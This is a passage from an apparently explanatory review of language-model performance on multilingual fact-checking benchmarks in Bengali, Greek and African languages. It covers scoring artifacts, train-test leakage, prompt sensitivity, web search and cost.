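| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2% / 0.80 | 81.3% / 0.53 | 30.6% / 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 77.8% / 0.49 | 72.9% / 0.45 | 68.1% / 0.42 |
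| Always "false" | 84.0% / 0.46 | 84.0% / 0.46 | 84.0% / 0.46 |

Liu, Cao and colleagues conclude that the GPT models and the larger Qwen3 models remain strong in Greek and Bengali, while the Llama and Mistral models become weaker. Macro F1 supports the first conclusion when the models are compared with always giving the same answer. In Bengali, Qwen3 is barely more accurate than always answering "false", but its macro F1 is much higher because it recognised some of the true claims.

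The second conclusion is less certain because the scoring heavily penalised unusable answers. In English, Mistral Large had an F1 of 0.872 for false claims and 0.605 for true ones. The average of these is 0.74, but the reported score is 0.49, which is their sum divided by three. The program evidently counted unusable answers as a third class with an F1 of zero, so even one such answer could cut a model's score by a third.

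Unusable answers may also explain Llama's 30.6% accuracy in Bengali. *MFMDQwen* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, tested Llama 3.3 70B again on 29 of the Bengali claims, and it got 22 right. On another Bengali dataset, in which the model checks a social media post against the original news article, its accuracy was 26.7% in the first study, but it was right on all 21 test posts in the second. Llama could evidently read Bengali well enough for these tasks, so the earlier failure probably came from the prompt or from how the program read its answers.

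### A model fine-tuned for financial misinformation

MFMDQwen is a version of Qwen3 8B that Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 4,837 examples in English, Chinese, Greek and Bengali. It had the best macro F1 on six of nine test sets, with the clearest gains in Chinese. It classified 26 of the 29 Bengali claims correctly, compared with 24 for the original Qwen3 8B. Each model classified 20 of the 21 Bengali posts correctly.

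Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute most models' near-perfect scores in Bengali to the small amount of data and the simplicity of the task. Their explanation is consistent with there being only 21 posts, and a difference of two claims out of 29 is too small to show that fine-tuning helped.

Each of the 144 claims exists in four languages, and Liu, Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all versions of a claim on the same side of the train-test split. If they didn't, the translated copies could inflate MFMDQwen's scores, as they could in the translated news datasets.

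### Labels are still necessary for testing

A team that prompts a model does not need labelled training data, but it still needs labelled test data to notice if the model gives every claim the same answer, as AfriqueQwen seems to have done.

The team also needs labels to choose a prompt. AfrIFact tried three versions of its instructions with Gemma 3 27B. On Swahili health claims with the relevant sentences marked, accuracy averaged 72.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points between versions. In the financial study, one version of Qwen3 14B had an F1 of 0.50 for true English claims. When it was prompted to judge as a participant in an Asia-Pacific market, its F1 fell to zero because it recognised none of the 23 true claims.

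Another language model can't simply replace human labels. When Shah gave fact-checking models misleading evidence, the models' accuracy fell faster than the scores a second model gave their reasoning, so a team that looked only at those scores would have underestimated the damage.

### Facts that the model never learned

Prompting also can't supply facts missing from a model's training. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics in Nigeria, and matching questions about Britain and the United States. Native speakers of Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin wrote the questions, which the team also translated into English. The models could not search the web.

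In English, the models averaged about 50% on British and American statistics but only 20% on Nigerian ones. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the average by another 9 points. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 28% in English. Letting the models answer Nigerian-language questions in English changed the averages by less than two points.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture, but 26% on statistics. A model like this could probably reject a false claim about who leads a country, but would need a search to check one about child mortality.

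Some of the Nigerian figures may have been too recent to appear in the models' training data. Eighty-one of the 100 answers come from a survey report published in 2025. Afolabi and colleagues argue that recency does not explain the models' performance, because the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census. However, there are only three such questions.

For questions about everyday culture, the problem may instead be the language. MBZUAI's *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa* describes a test in which models had learned facts about African cultures but failed to retrieve them when questioned in an African language. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the web covers culture much better than it covers official statistics, so models learn more cultural facts that they can then fail to retrieve when the language changes.

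Web search can fill some gaps. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about BBC news from the same day, in six languages. The chatbots in one comparison scored 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it.

The chatbots' average accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. More than 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right source. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The BBC is easy to find online, so the chatbots would probably make more errors with reports in small local newspapers.

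Chatbots that search for information can still be misled by a question. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to the questions, the chatbots' accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. The worst chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. This weakness matters for fact-checking because people who ask about a rumour may assume that it is true. The study did not include Bangla or any African language.

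Evidence in English can help with claims that are not purely local. In *Multi-Agent Cross-Lingual Veracity Assessment for Explainable Fake News Detection*, Irnawan, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used language models to check COVID-19 claims in other languages against credible English sources, and reported good results on three datasets.

### Familiar test items and cost

A language model's pretraining data may include the answers to a test. Snopes publishes its verdicts, so GPT-4.1 might classify a financial claim correctly because it was trained on the article that debunked it, even if the claim is presented in Bengali. Comparing the model's accuracy on claims that Snopes checked before and after its training ended would show how much this matters. The risk is lower for GPT-5.2 on AfrIFact because the claims are new, although the articles behind them were already public.

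Cost depends on the number of texts. AfrIFact's tests with GPT models cost about $400. With 14,828 test claims and four versions of the prompt, GPT-5.2 gave about 59,000 answers, at less than one cent each. At that rate, a fact-checking organisation with a hundred claims a day would pay less than a dollar a day. A platform that checked a million posts a day would pay more than $6,000 daily, not counting the cost of finding evidence. Companies usually charge by the token, so text costs more in languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens.

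### Newer models

The strongest public models in December 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. No published study seems to have tested them on fact-checking in Bangla or the African languages in AfrIFact. GPT-5.2 is several versions older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The Bangla health study used only small models, and the financial studies used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier or smaller models. The models in *NaijaFacts*, the most recent of these tests, also have successors.

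Older results could therefore be misleading about what current models can do. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that language models were less reliable fact-checkers in underrepresented languages, but GPT-5.2 has since come within five points of its English score on AfrIFact's health claims. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares several Claude models on general knowledge questions translated from English. Their Yorùbá scores were 87.0% to 98.5% of their English scores, and their Bengali scores were 95.4% to 99.2%. These questions test comprehension of the language but not knowledge of local events.

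AfrIFact is public, so anyone could test the newest models on it. But a high score from a model trained after April 2026 would be harder to interpret than GPT-5.2's, because the model's training data may include AfrIFact's labels.
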